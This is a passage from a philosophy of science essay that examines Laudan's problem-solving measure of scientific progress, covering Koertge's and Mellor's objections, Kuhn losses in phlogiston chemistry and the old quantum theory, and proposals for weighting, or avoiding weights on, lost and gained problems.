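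Laudan had two reasons for leaving truth out of the test for a solved problem. He thought that scientists already speak this way, since they readily grant that Ptolemy explained the backward motion of the planets and that Newton explained why the earth bulges at the equator. He also wanted to avoid circularity. In his view, we judge a theory by the problems it solves, so we can't have to judge the theory before deciding whether it has solved a problem.

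Another advantage is that people who disagree about a theory can still agree on whether it passes the test. Lavoisier did not believe in phlogiston, but he could have granted that the similarity of metals follows from the assumption that they all contain it.

Whether a theory approximately solves a problem depends on how the problem is described. In Musgrave's example of Mercury, the shift that Newton's theory leaves unexplained is only about 43 seconds of arc a century, or roughly one hundredth of a degree. If the problem is Mercury's orbit, Newton's theory describes it very nearly correctly and arguably solves the problem. If the problem is the extra shift, the theory doesn't explain any of it. So the wording of the list can affect both how many problems there are and which theories have solved them.

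Koertge tried the test on two awkward cases. One was the theory that all snow is pink, which answers the question of what colour snow is. Laudan's test rejects it, because a theory has to imply what people have observed, and they have observed that snow is white. Her other case, an almanac that lists the dates of full moons, is harder, because each date follows trivially from being printed there. If that were enough, the best theory of anything would be a complete list of the observations. Laudan's definition in the book requires that a theory function "significantly" in deriving the problem, which presumably excludes a mere list, but the test then depends on what "significantly" means.

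A theory that contradicts itself raises a similar difficulty. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so such a theory would solve every problem on any list. Laudan's answer was that it would also have as many anomalies as solved problems. In the running example it would solve all fifteen problems and have fifteen anomalies, for a score of zero. This answer works only if a problem can be both solved by a theory and an anomaly for it, which Laudan's own definition of an anomaly rules out. Relying on the formula's penalty for conceptual problems would be simpler, although that penalty would have to be very large.

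### Koertge's madhouse

Koertge's main objection was that Laudan gave two incompatible accounts of what counts as a solution. One was the logical test, and the other was that a problem is solved when scientists properly stop regarding it as unanswered, with "properly" judged by the standards of their time. If the scientists of some period insisted that only a true or well-confirmed theory could solve a problem, a theory could pass the logical test and fail by their standards.

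She also thought that a theory could meet both conditions and still be absurd. To show this, she imagined two inmates of a madhouse who have read Laudan. The first feels that he is Napoleon and wants to know why he is. The second tells him that he is the greatest person who ever lived, and that Napoleon was the greatest person who ever lived, so he must be Napoleon. The conclusion follows from the premises, and it meets the standards of the madhouse, where an answer is acceptable if it is pleasing.

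The second inmate then notices a new problem. If his friend is Napoleon, why doesn't he have a white horse? The first replies that everyone hates him for his greatness and torments him in every way they can, including by denying him a horse. The inmates have now solved two problems without creating any anomalies that they recognise. Koertge concluded that they have made progress by Laudan's measure.

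She expected him to reply that this was not *scientific* progress, because the standards of a madhouse are not those of science. She thought this reply would be reasonable but would oblige him to say what the standards of science are. It is hard to see how he could do that if the standards keep changing and he won't appeal to truth or confirmation.

Laudan replied that she had misread him. He believed that methods change over time, but not that people may adopt any method they like. At a given time, some methods are sounder and better argued for than others, and the best available method should settle disputes between theories even if a better one later replaces it. He pointed out that his book contained detailed proposals for choosing among methods, all of which would presumably count against a rule like "If it pleases me, it is true."

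He answered the complaint that he treated all solutions as equally good by saying that he was appraising theories, not individual solutions. He held that Einstein's theory solves the problem of falling bodies better than Newton's only in the sense that Einstein's theory does better overall. A theory can solve a few problems and still be a bad theory.

This second reply is more useful for counting. The doctors, who think the man is deluded, can explain why his birth certificate has a different name on it and why his sister recognises him. These are two anomalies for the inmates' theory. It also has a conceptual problem, because it conflicts with the well-founded belief that Napoleon died in 1821. Two solved problems minus two anomalies and one conceptual problem gives a score of −1. But Laudan had defined a problem as something that people want explained, and neither inmate cares about the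 birth certificate or the sister, so they could avoid this score by leaving both off the list. His logical test is harmless only if the list of problems is reasonable.

### Mellor's question about entailment

The other critic, the Cambridge philosopher D. H. Mellor, thought that a theory solves a problem only for people who believe it. In *Some Problems about Solving Problems*, Mellor (1981) asked why, if a false theory can solve a problem, we could not explain falling bodies by supposing that invisible springs connect them to the earth. He also noticed that Laudan used the past tense when he wrote that Ptolemy's theory "solved" the problem of the planets' backward motion. If truth and evidence are irrelevant, the theory should still solve the problem now, yet nobody today would offer it as a solution.

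Mellor's deepest objection was to Laudan's requirement that a theory entail the problem it solves. Entailment is valuable because it preserves truth, so whatever a true theory entails is also true. But Laudan allowed a theory to solve a problem without being true, and Mellor could not see why he then insisted on entailment.

Laudan answered that Mellor had confused a theory's having a truth value with our knowing what it is. A theory is either true or false, whether or not we can find out which, and entailment requires only that. This is correct as a point of logic, but it doesn't quite answer Mellor's question, which was why we should care what a theory entails if we don't care whether it is true.

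Someone who valued theories only for their predictions would have an easy answer. Ptolemy's theory predicted where Mars would appear, and people could use that prediction whatever they thought about epicycles. Laudan could have given a similar answer, but he rejected the view that theories are only instruments for prediction. He insisted that they make claims about the world that are true or false, though he didn't think we could tell which are true.

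Mellor's alternative was less demanding than Laudan feared, because it required only that people believe the theories they use as solutions, not that anyone prove them true. Mellor argued that we trust our lives to aircraft, so it would be odd to say that we don't believe the mature theories behind them. He made an exception for theories still at an early stage.

That plausibly describes how people treat explanations they rely on, but it would make a count useless for comparing theories. Suppose a theory solves nothing unless the person counting believes it. In the running example, a supporter of the new theory would count 13 solved problems and no anomalies for it, and no solved problems and 13 anomalies for the old theory, so the new theory would lead by 13 to −13. A supporter of the old theory would find it ahead by 10 to −10. Everyone would find their own theory ahead, and nobody would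 find a Kuhn loss in a change they approve of.

This shows why Laudan needed a test that does not depend on belief. It is not an objection to Mellor's view of explanation, since he was not proposing a way to count. The drawback of Laudan's test is that if a spring theory really did imply how bodies fall, he would have to say that it solves that problem and look for its faults elsewhere. It would have many others, such as failing to explain why nothing ever gets tangled in the springs.

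### When the standards change

Laudan also held that the standards for a solution change, so an answer that satisfied one generation may not satisfy the next. Koertge reports that one of Laudan's examples was the kinetic theory of gases, which explains a gas's pressure by the motion of its molecules. In its simple form, the theory implies that halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure. That is nearly right, but real gases deviate from it, especially when highly compressed. By the 1870s, when Johannes van der Waals corrected the theory to allow for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, physicists no longer considered the simple version an adequate solution.

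Koertge was not convinced that any basic standard had changed. In her view, scientists had always preferred theories whose predictions fall within the error of their measurements, and their measurements had become more accurate. The distinction is reasonable, but a problem that used to count as solved no longer does, whether the standard rose or the instruments improved.

Suppose this happens to three of the eight retained problems in the running example, and only the old theory's solutions are too rough. The old theory now solves 7 problems and has 8 anomalies, so its score falls from 5 to −1. The new theory still scores 11, so its lead doubles from 6 to 12. Stricter standards could just as easily hurt a new theory whose early solutions are rougher than those of a long-established rival.

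In a postscript, Koertge accepted that some deeper standards may have changed too, and offered better examples than Laudan's. Ptolemy thought a theory adequate if it matched any one of a cluster of observations, whereas Tycho Brahe and Kepler began to allow systematically for measurement error. Galileo found a way to support an ideal law that no actual experiment exactly obeys, by showing that results get closer to it as one removes disturbances such as friction. Later scientists came to accept explanations that give only probabilities. Each of these changes affects what can count as a solution. For example, a theory that agreed with one observation out of ten could get credit by Ptolemy's standard, but Kepler would also have considered the other nine.

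Which standards to use depends partly on the purpose of the count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of whether past scientists chose rationally from the question of whether science progressed. We have to use Cavendish's own standards and the evidence he had to decide whether he was reasonable to stay with phlogiston in 1784. But to decide whether the change to oxygen was progress, we need to judge both theories by the same standards, which need not be his.

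Koertge thought we could often justify using the later standards, because standards can improve just as theories do. A better standard should explain why the earlier one worked as well as it did. For example, people often judge how likely something is without considering how common it is. Modern statistics shows that this is a mistake, but also that it does little harm when all the possibilities are about equally common or when there is a lot of evidence.

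Where a later standard explains the success of an earlier one in this way, there is a good case for applying it to both theories. But not every change in standards is of this kind. Nineteenth-century chemists weighed substances far more accurately than the phlogiston chemists had and held theories to a higher standard on weights, but for a long time they did not expect a theory to explain the qualities of compounds. Judging both theories by nineteenth-century standards would therefore favour Lavoisier, because his chemistry was strongest on weights.

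## Deciding whether an answer has been lost

Someone who judged chemistry by nineteenth-century standards would leave the question of why metals are alike off the list of problems. When the old theory had an answer that the new theory lacks, we can leave the problem out in this way, count the answer as lost, or record that the new theory has no answer yet but may find one. This choice can change the totals as much as a new discovery would.

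In the running example, the old theory solves two problems that the new theory does not. So far we have counted both as lost, giving the old theory a point for each and taking a point for each from the new theory. If we expect the new theory to recover the answers, we might let the old theory keep its two points without yet deducting any from the new theory. If we decide that the two questions rested on a mistake, we stop counting them in either score.

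| Treatment of the two missing answers | Old theory | New theory | New theory's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 5 | 11 | +6 |
| Awaiting recovery | 5 | 13 | +8 |
| Taken off the list | 3 | 13 | +10 |
| Actually recovered | 5 | 15 | +10 |

Taking a question off the list increases the new theory's lead as much as answering it would, and is usually much easier. Dellsén (2018), in *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts*, points out that on Laudan's account a field can progress without changing any of its theories, when researchers come to regard an unsolved problem as a pseudo-problem.

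When the scores are closer, dismissing old questions as bad ones can change which theory wins. Suppose the new theory loses five of the old theory's ten answers and gains four. It then has nine answers and five losses, so it scores 9 − 5 = 4. The old theory has ten answers but lacks the four new ones, so it wins with 10 − 4 = 6. If the new theory's supporters then persuade everyone that two of the five lost answers addressed bad questions, the new theory scores 9 − 3 = 6 and beats the old theory, which scores 8 − 4 = 4.

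### Questions that presuppose something false

An obviated question is one that a theory rejects because the theory denies something the question presupposes. Grobler (2023), in *Incommensurability Explained in the Terms of Presuppositions*, gives the everyday example "Has Mary quit smoking?", which presupposes that Mary used to smoke. Grobler thinks that if she never did, neither "yes" nor "no" is true, and the right response is to say that she has never smoked.

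His scientific example is the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all of space and carried light waves. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure how fast the earth moves through it, and found no motion. Physicists at first still assumed that the question made sense, and tried to explain why the experiment had failed. They suggested that the earth might drag some ether along with it, or that moving objects might shrink slightly in the direction of travel. After Einstein published special relativity in 1905, physicists could do without the ether, so there was no longer any speed through it to measure.

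Physicists never had a satisfactory answer to that question, so they did not lose one. Phlogiston chemists, however, had answers to questions about phlogiston. Koertge reports Grünbaum's point that oxygen chemistry cannot answer these questions and can only remove the need to answer them, by challenging what they presuppose.

Many of the phlogiston chemists' questions were not about phlogiston, so chemistry could still have lost answers when it gave up phlogiston. The SHiPS Resource Center, a teaching site on the history of science, explains that these chemists could heat a metal until it turned into a powder called a calx, then turn the calx back into metal with charcoal. They thought the charcoal supplied the phlogiston that the metal had lost. Lavoisier's followers could explain this by saying that the charcoal takes oxygen from the calx, so chemistry kept an answer to why charcoal restores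 a metal.

Phlogiston chemists could also say where a metal's phlogiston goes during heating, namely into the air. Lavoisier's theory eliminates that question because it denies that phlogiston exists. But the question of why metals are alike doesn't presuppose phlogiston. Metals do share many properties, and Lavoisier could not say why, so the phlogiston chemists' answer was lost.

The question "Which shared ingredient makes metals alike?" assumes that there is one, so Lavoisier could have rejected the question instead of admitting that he had no answer. To prevent this, we should describe each problem in words that both sides accept, and take a question off the list only if we cannot restate it without the disputed assumption. Laudan defines an empirical problem as a supposed fact about the world, which helps because the supposed fact here is just that metals are alike.

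Koertge thought that obviated questions caused no difficulty on Laudan's own account, because Laudan recognised a problem only where people wanted an explanation, and the oxygen chemists did not want this one. That avoids the difficulty, but it also hides a real loss. It lets whoever draws up the list decide which questions are legitimate.

Worrall would rather not have a category of obviated questions. If Mary never smoked, he would say that the answer to whether she has quit is "no". An oxygen chemist could also say "no" when asked whether a burning candle gives off phlogiston. The question would then count as a retained problem that both theories answer, so the new theory's lead would be the same as if we had taken the question off the list. But this works only for yes-or-no questions, and "no" doesn't answer the question of where the phlogiston goes.

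We can reasonably accept that a question is obviated when scientists had independent grounds for rejecting what it presupposes. Lavoisier's case against phlogiston relied heavily on the weights of substances before and after burning, and he would have had that case even if nobody had asked where phlogiston goes. If the only reason for rejecting a question is that the new theory can't answer it, we should count the answer as lost.

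### Answers that may come back

Descartes had explained why the planets orbit in the same plane, and Newton did not. Grobler calls this a loan rather than a loss. Descartes's explanation assumed that bodies move only because other bodies push them. By dropping that assumption, Newton could propose a law of gravity that explained many other things. His theory did not rule out a later explanation of the shared plane, and Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace provided one in the second half of the eighteenth century. They proposed that the sun and planets had formed from a single rotating cloud.

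But in 1700 nobody could have known that physicists would recover this answer. Most theories leave room for a future explanation, so that alone isn't enough to count an answer as awaiting recovery. Lavoisier's chemistry left room for an explanation of why metals are alike, and scientists eventually found one. According to *Lost in Innovation*, an online essay about phlogiston, the properties of metals come from free electrons. Most chemists had accepted Lavoisier's theory by 1789, as the philosopher Paul Thagard notes in a passage that Chang quotes, but physicists did not discover the electron until 1897. Anyone who had marked this answer as awaiting recovery in 1789 would have been right, but nobody could have confirmed it for more than a century.

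It therefore seems best to score an answer as lost until someone recovers it, and to record any hope of recovery in a separate note. Laudan's definitions lead to the same result, since the unanswered problem remains an anomaly for the new theory, however promising that theory looks.

When a lost answer is recovered, we still have to decide which theory to credit. Metals are alike because of how their electrons behave. Lavoisier knew nothing about electrons, so his own theory never explained the likeness. But if we compare research traditions instead of individual theories, we can credit the recovery to the chemistry that developed from his.

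### Is it a loss to give up a false answer?

The phlogiston chemists' explanation of metals was false, since phlogiston does not exist. Bird would not count giving it up as a loss. He thinks replacing a false theory with a true one is plainly progress, even if the true theory solves fewer problems at first, which makes the change a step backwards by Laudan's measure.

*Reevaluando el progreso científico como resolución de problemas* (Islas, 2014) recounts an argument that Bird based on a real belief. Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar, believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. Suppose someone invents a theory that implies this. By Laudan's measure, science has solved a problem and progressed. If a student then shows that the solution is false, science seems to have lost a solution and gone backwards. According to Bird, science made no progress until the student's discovery.

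If the student discovered that goat's blood does not split diamonds, there is no longer a supposed fact to explain, so the problem comes off the list and science loses nothing by giving up the theory. If another theory can explain why the diamonds survive, their survival is also an anomaly for the old theory, and the change counts as progress by Laudan's measure.

Bird's objection is stronger if the student refutes only the explanation, while everyone still believes that goat's blood splits diamonds. On Laudan's test, a false theory can solve a problem, so the number of solved problems falls if scientists give up the theory without replacing it. Laudan would have to call this a step backwards, even though the scientists have one fewer false belief.

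Islas defends Kuhn and Laudan by saying that they judge solutions as adequate or inadequate, not true or false, so the student cannot have shown that the solution was false in their sense. But Bird is criticising this very view, so the defence gives him no reason to change his mind. Islas also argues that science can give up some solutions without becoming worse at solving problems. That is true in the running example, where five gains outweigh two losses, but the student had no gains to offer. Islas admits that it would be useful to know how many losses a tradition can have before we should say it has become worse at solving problems.

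### Progress as knowledge, truthlikeness or understanding

Bird himself holds that science progresses when, and only when, scientific knowledge increases. We can know only what is true, so giving up a false answer cannot reduce what we know.

Knowledge also requires justification, which is how Bird's view differs from the view that progress means getting closer to the truth. One of his examples is René Blondlot, a French physicist who believed on bad evidence that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays. N-rays do not exist, but if scientists had later found something that fitted his description, Blondlot's belief would have been true by luck, and Bird thinks it still would not have been progress.

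In *Scientific Progress*, Rowbottom replies that Blondlot held several other false beliefs about his evidence, which might have outweighed the one that turned out to be true. He argues, against Bird, that getting rid of a false belief is progress in itself, other things being equal. For example, hundreds of papers in the 1970s discussed polywater, a supposed new form of water that scientists now think never existed. They may have lost some explanations when they gave it up, but their beliefs about water became more accurate.

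The philosophers Ilkka Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie measure how close a theory is to the truth by first listing all the ways the world could be, as described in some language. Exactly one of these descriptions, C*, is completely true. A theory T then gets a truthlikeness score between 0 and 1, written Tr(T, C*), based on how closely the possibilities it allows resemble C*. On this account, science progresses when a theory with a higher score replaces one with a lower score.

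Dellsén describes a partial answer to Laudan's complaint that we cannot tell how close our theories are to the truth. We can estimate a theory's truthlikeness from the evidence E:

expected truthlikeness = the sum, over all possibilities Cᵢ, of Pr(Cᵢ given E) × Tr(T, Cᵢ)

For example, suppose the evidence leaves only two possibilities, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If a theory's truthlikeness would be 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, its expected truthlikeness is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The estimate is only as reliable as the probabilities, and Laudan would probably have directed his objection at them.

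Another objection, from the philosopher David Miller, is that truthlikeness depends on the language we use. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann says it is cold, rainy and windy, so she is wrong on one point. Bob says it is cold, dry and still, so he is wrong on all three. Now replace "rainy" with a word meaning "hot and rainy, or cold and dry", and replace "windy" with a word meaning "hot and windy, or cold and still". Both new words apply to the actual weather and to the weather Bob described, so he is now wrong only about the temperature. Neither applies to the weather Ann described, so she is now wrong on all three points.

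The new words are odd, but they can express everything the old ones could. Unless some language is the right one for comparing theories, their ranking by truthlikeness can change with the vocabulary. Dividing problems raises much the same difficulty, so appealing to truthlikeness doesn't easily avoid it.

Dellsén also discusses the view that progress is an increase in understanding, meaning the ability to explain things correctly and predict them reliably. On this view, giving up a false explanation is not in itself a loss, but giving up reliable predictions is. Ptolemy's explanation of why Mars appears to move backwards was false, but astronomers would still have lost some understanding if they had abandoned his theory before they had another way to predict the planet's position.

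### Counting only the true answers

We could build Bird's concern into the count by giving credit only for true answers. In the running example, suppose both lost answers were false. The old theory then solves only eight problems and has five anomalies, so it scores 3. The two problems the new theory can't solve no longer count against it, because no rival has truly solved them, so it scores 13. Its lead rises from 6 to 10.

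But we must check the new theory's answers as well. Lavoisier's account of the heat of a fire relied on caloric, which does not exist either. If three of the new theory's five gains were also false, it would solve ten problems and have no anomalies, for a score of 10. The old theory would solve eight and have two anomalies, for a score of 6, so the lead would be only 4. The retained problems need checking too. Both theories explained why charcoal restores a metal, but only Lavoisier's explanation was right.

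Laudan would have doubted that we can make this check, because scientists have so often been wrong about which theories were true. Bird replies that some scientific claims have never been refuted, such as the claim that chemical substances consist of atoms. Islas objects that Lavoisier did not accept this claim, since he thought that nothing was known about atoms. But Lavoisier did not refute the claim by declining to accept it, so Bird's example still holds.

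I would count the loss of a false answer if its question is still a good one. Goat's blood does not split diamonds, so there is nothing to explain. But metals really are alike, and for more than a century after Lavoisier chemists had no good explanation of why. A count should include that loss, with a note that the old answer was false, so that readers who agree with Bird can leave it out of the total.

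### A physical constant that changed and changed back

With phlogiston, we know that the old answer was false. In other cases the old answer is right, but nobody can tell at the time scientists give it up. *Kuhn Losses Regained* (Midwinter and Janssen 2012) describes one such case, which the American physicist John Van Vleck, later Kuhn's doctoral supervisor, liked to point out.

Some molecules, such as hydrogen chloride, have a positive end and a negative end. A molecule's dipole moment, μ, measures how much charge is separated and how far apart it is. In an electric field these molecules tend to line up, but their constant motion keeps knocking them out of line. According to the Langevin-Debye formula, the average effect of the lining up, for each molecule, is proportional to

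Cμ² / kT

Here T is the temperature, k is a constant that converts temperature into energy, and C is a plain number. In classical physics, C is 1/3 for almost any assumed molecular structure.

Physicists used this formula to calculate the dipole moment μ from measurements of how strongly a gas responds to an electric field. The measurements gave them Cμ², so the larger they took C to be, the smaller the μ they got.

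In the early 1920s many physicists used what we now call the old quantum theory, which allowed atoms and molecules only certain states of motion. It was most successful at explaining spectra, the frequencies of light that atoms and molecules emit or absorb. In 1921 Wolfgang Pauli used it to recalculate C. His result made the dipole moment of hydrogen chloride smaller than the classical value by a factor of 2.1471. Since the measured value of Cμ² had not changed, his C must have been 2.1471², or about 4.6, times the classical one, which makes it roughly 1.5.

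In February 1926 Linus Pauling submitted a paper that used a different version of the quantum rules. His value of C was almost fourteen times the classical one, and the calculated dipole moment of hydrogen chloride fell to no more than a third of its 1912 value. Later that year, four papers reported that the new quantum mechanics gave C = 1/3 again, which returned the calculated dipole moment to its 1912 value.

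Pauli noticed that his result differed from the classical one, but he did not see this as a fault. He suggested a way to test the two theories. Spectra showed the distance between the nuclei in hydrogen chloride, and he argued that the separated charges could not be farther apart than that. If the classical formula required a greater distance, physicists would have to reject the formula.

C. T. Zahn tried the test in 1924. The spectra allowed a dipole moment of up to 6 times the classical value, or 13 times Pauli's, so the experiment could not rule out either value. Judging by the experiments that Van Vleck later cited, reliable evidence for 1/3 became available only after quantum mechanics had restored it.

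### A loss that physicists could see

The old quantum theory also had trouble with dispersion, the way a material bends light of different frequencies by different amounts. Usually the bending increases with frequency, but in certain ranges it decreases. Experiments showed that these ranges lie around the frequencies that the material absorbs, as classical theories predicted. Theories based on Niels Bohr's model of the atom instead predicted them around the frequencies at which electrons orbit, which usually differ from the absorption frequencies.

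Physicists had the evidence for this loss all along. Midwinter and Janssen say that supporters of the new dispersion theories tended to ignore the problem, but Bohr objected early. In 1922 Paul Epstein concluded that the foundations of these theories must be wrong. Hendrik Kramers recovered the classical result in 1924, two years before anyone recovered the value of C.

Someone counting losses in 1921 could therefore have listed dispersion, but had no experimental reason to list C. The value of 1/3 for C was not an accepted fact, so in Laudan's terms it was not an empirical problem that the old quantum theory could fail to solve.

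A very careful observer might have recorded a conceptual problem instead. Physicists expected quantum results to approach classical ones at high temperatures, and Pauli's did not. Van Vleck later made this his most persuasive argument, and he called the old quantum results "wonderful nonsense". But Pauli's paper made little impression on him when he first read it as a graduate student, when he, like many physicists at the time, was mainly interested in spectra.

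### Why a count needs a date

Suppose that in the running example the old quantum theory replaces classical physics. The two losses are dispersion and the value of C, and the five gains are results about spectra. These totals are invented, but they show how the date affects the count.

In 1921 the value of C is not on the list of problems. Classical physics solves nine problems and has five anomalies, so it scores 4. The old quantum theory solves thirteen and has one anomaly, dispersion, so it scores 12. Later evidence adds the value of C to the list as a second loss, while Kramers's work turns dispersion into a retained problem.

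| Theories compared | Evidence used | Classical physics | Old quantum theory | Old quantum theory's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of 1921 | 1921 | 4 | 12 | +8 |
| As of 1921 | After 1926 | 5 | 11 | +6 |
| As of 1924, with Kramers | 1924 | 4 | 14 | +10 |
| As of 1924, with Kramers | After 1926 | 5 | 13 | +8 |

The count made in 1921 overstates the lead by two points. More careful counting could have corrected one of them, since entering the high-temperature mismatch as a conceptual problem would have reduced the lead from 8 to 7, but correcting the other required new measurements. It is also debatable whether the old quantum theory should get credit for Kramers's result, because Kramers, Bohr and John Slater soon made it part of another theory, which abandoned several of the old quantum theory's basic assumptions.

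A count therefore needs a date for the theories and a date for the evidence, which may differ. As with standards, the right date for the evidence depends on the purpose of the count. We need the evidence available in 1921 to judge whether physicists were reasonable to prefer the old quantum theory then, but today's evidence to judge whether the change was progress. Laudan used the evidence of the time when he judged that it was irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s, even though it is rational to accept a rather similar theory now.

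Questions that scientists have rejected can also come back. Before Newton, seventeenth-century philosophers who explained nature by matter in motion thought they had permanently removed innate tendencies from science. Kuhn pointed out that Newtonian gravity, understood as an innate attraction between particles, brought something like them back. A list of questions drawn up in 1650 might have left out all those about such tendencies, but one drawn up a century later would have had to include how strongly bodies attract each other.

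## Weighting the problems, and comparing without weights

Taking a problem off the list amounts to giving it a weight of zero. People can also keep a problem but decide that it matters less than they thought. As *The Noetic Approach* explains, problem-solving accounts allow science to progress by downgrading a problem that perhaps nobody can solve. In the running example, halving the importance of the two lost problems raises the new theory's lead from 6 to 8, although nobody has learned anything new. Laudan therefore needed rules for importance that a theory's supporters could not adjust in its favor.

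### Laudan's rules for importance

Moser summarises the rules for weighting problems that Laudan proposed in 1977. Once one theory has solved a problem, that problem becomes important for rival theories. If a problem has been an anomaly for one theory, any theory that solves it has solved an important problem. Problems about the basic natural processes that scientists use to explain other processes are also important. A general problem matters more than its special cases because solving it solves them too. For example, explaining how all the planets move also explains how Mars moves.

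An anomaly also counts more against a theory the larger the gap between the theory's prediction and the experimental result, and the longer the theory fails to deal with it.

Most of these rules rely on matters of record. If both sides agree on what a solution is, they can look up whether a rival had solved a problem and how long a theory had failed to solve it. But which processes count as basic depends on the tradition. Descartes's followers explained all motion by pushing, so for them collisions were basic. Newton's followers gave gravity a similar place. A phlogiston chemist could call the likeness of metals a basic problem because it concerned phlogiston, one of his ingredients of matter, while a chemist who no longer believed in phlogiston could call the likeness a curiosity.

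The more neutral rules don't help much with Kuhn losses. Each gain and each loss is a problem that one theory has solved and the other has not, so the rules about rivals and anomalies make both important. The rule about generality compares a problem only with its own special cases, so we can't use it to decide whether explaining the likeness of metals matters more than explaining the gain in weight during burning.

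Laudan's rule about age favours the new theory at first, because a Kuhn loss starts out as a new failure of that theory, while some of the old theory's failures may go back decades. In 1789 Lavoisier's followers had only just lost the ability to explain why metals are alike. A century later, by the same rule, that failure should have counted for more.

In the running example, suppose each theory earns one point per solved problem, the old theory loses one point for each of its five anomalies, and the new theory loses v points for each of its two. The new theory then scores 13 − 2v and the old theory still scores 5, so the new theory leads by 8 − 2v. If v rises above 4, the old theory moves ahead, even though neither theory has changed. It seems reasonable to be patient with a young theory, but Laudan did not say how quickly that patience should run out.

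A problem's size and age can also support opposite judgements of its weight. By 1915 the extra shift in Mercury's orbit was an old problem for Newton's mechanics, which makes it serious, but the shift was tiny, which makes it minor. Laudan's rules support both judgements but provide no way to combine them.

### The lack of a common scale

These rules can establish at most that one problem matters more than another, but the formula requires a number for how much more. Collingwood thought that a loss could not be weighed against a gain at all. Later philosophers raised related doubts about Laudan's measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nicholas Rescher and Scott Kleiner on the difficulty of finding a proper framework for identifying and counting problems, and Shan lists the weighing of problems among the four main objections to Kuhn's and Laudan's accounts.

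Weighting is hardest when anomalies have to be compared with conceptual problems. The error in a wrong prediction can be measured, for example in seconds of arc, but nobody has a unit for how obscure the idea of absolute space is, or a way to convert that obscurity into an equivalent prediction error.

Laudan's remark that conceptual problems are at least as important as empirical ones can support either side. Suppose the new theory in the running example has four more conceptual problems than the old one. If each has the same weight as an empirical problem, the new theory is still ahead by 2. If each has twice that weight, so that it cancels one gain, the new theory is behind by 2.

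Kuhn made a similar point about the qualities scientists look for in a theory, such as accuracy and simplicity. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, explains that two scientists could agree on all these qualities, weight them differently and choose different theories, and that Kuhn would not call either irrational. Scientists may also interpret the qualities differently, as Boyer Kassem notes in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026). Kuhn thought Copernicus's astronomy was mathematically simpler than Ptolemy's, but that predicting a planet's position took just as much work. Okasha suggests treating these two kinds of simplicity as separate qualities, which removes the ambiguity but adds another weight to choose.

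### How heavy would the losses have to be?

We can often do without exact weights by asking what weights would change the result. In the running example, let each gain have a weight of 1 and each loss a weight of w, whether it counts for the old theory or against the new one. The retained problems still cancel out, so the new theory's lead is

2 × (5 − 2w) = 10 − 4w

This is zero when w = 5/2. The new theory is ahead if a lost problem weighs less than 2.5 times as much as a gained one, and behind if it weighs more.

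| Weight of each lost problem | Old theory | New theory | New theory's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | +6 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 4 | 11 | 5 | −6 |

With G gains and L losses, the break-even weight is G/L. If the problems within each group differ in importance, the old theory scores higher when the average loss weighs more than G/L times the average gain.

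It is better to report this threshold than a single total, because "ahead by 6" is true only if every problem matters equally, which hardly anyone believes. Readers can check "ahead unless a lost problem matters more than two and a half times as much as a gain" against their own judgement. They don't need to decide whether the likeness of metals counts for 1.3 gains or 1.8, because the new theory is ahead either way.

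The break-even weight also shows how fragile a result is. Suppose the new theory loses three of the old theory's ten answers and gains four. It leads by 11 to 10 with equal weights, but the break-even weight is only 4/3, so anyone who thinks each lost problem is more than a third more important than each gained one should prefer the old theory.

A threshold still depends on how we divide the problems and on any conceptual problems. Merging the five gains into three lowers it from 2.5 to 1.5. Adding four conceptual problems, each with a weight of 1, also lowers it to 1.5, because the lead becomes 6 − 4w. Anyone who reports a threshold should therefore publish the list of problems with it.

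None of this would satisfy Collingwood. Someone who thinks that losses and gains have no common measure cannot say whether a loss is worth more or less than two and a half gains, so they need a way to compare theories without weights.

### More successes and fewer failures

In 2000, the Dutch philosopher of science Theo Kuipers proposed a way to compare theories without weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required a better theory to have more successes and fewer counterexamples, in the sense of set inclusion. The new theory must keep all the old theory's successes, and every counterexample to the new theory must also be a counterexample to the old one.

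Kuipers's rule allows a theory to be an improvement even if observations contradict it. For example, adding Neptune to the Newtonian solar system explained why Uranus strayed from its predicted path. The eight-planet system kept the successes of the seven-planet one, at least within the accuracy of the measurements. It still gave the wrong figure for Mercury's orbit, but so did the earlier system. By Kuipers's rule this was progress, and we can say so without deciding how much Uranus matters compared with Mercury.

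Like the requirement of full retention, the rule doesn't allow such a verdict if even one answer is lost, no matter how many gains there are. It therefore leaves the two theories in the running example unranked.

There is a good reason for this strictness. If a theory solves everything its rival solves and more, it comes out ahead whatever positive weights we give the problems. If it has lost even one answer, some choice of weights puts its rival ahead. With five hundred gains of weight 1, for example, giving the one loss a weight of 501 is enough. Comparison by inclusion therefore avoids choosing weights by giving a verdict only when every possible set of weights, including absurd ones, would give the same one.

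The philosopher Isaac Levi had met the same difficulty in the 1960s, when he compared answers to a question by how informative and how probable they are. Suppose a patient has one of eleven diseases. One doctor narrows them to two and has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Another narrows them only to seven, but has a 90 per cent chance of being right. The first answer is more informative and the second is more probable, so neither is better on both counts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, most answers would be incomparable if a better answer had to win on both.

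Levi made them comparable by introducing a weight, a, which represents how willing someone is to risk being wrong. The value of an answer is

a × information + (1 − a) × probability

where a lies between 0 and 1/2. An exact diagnosis would rule out ten of the eleven diseases. The first doctor rules out nine, so that answer's information is 0.9. The second rules out four, for a score of 0.4. If a is 0.3, the cautious answer wins by 0.75 to 0.62. If a is 0.48, the bolder answer wins by about 0.69 to 0.66. The result changes at a = 4/9. Levi's weight lets us rank every pair of answers, but people who differ in boldness may rank them differently.

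Another way to avoid weights is to compare theories on only a few broad qualities. Scorzato (2016), in *A simple model of scientific progress*, uses two, accuracy and conciseness. He counts a change as progress if it improves one without worsening the other, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

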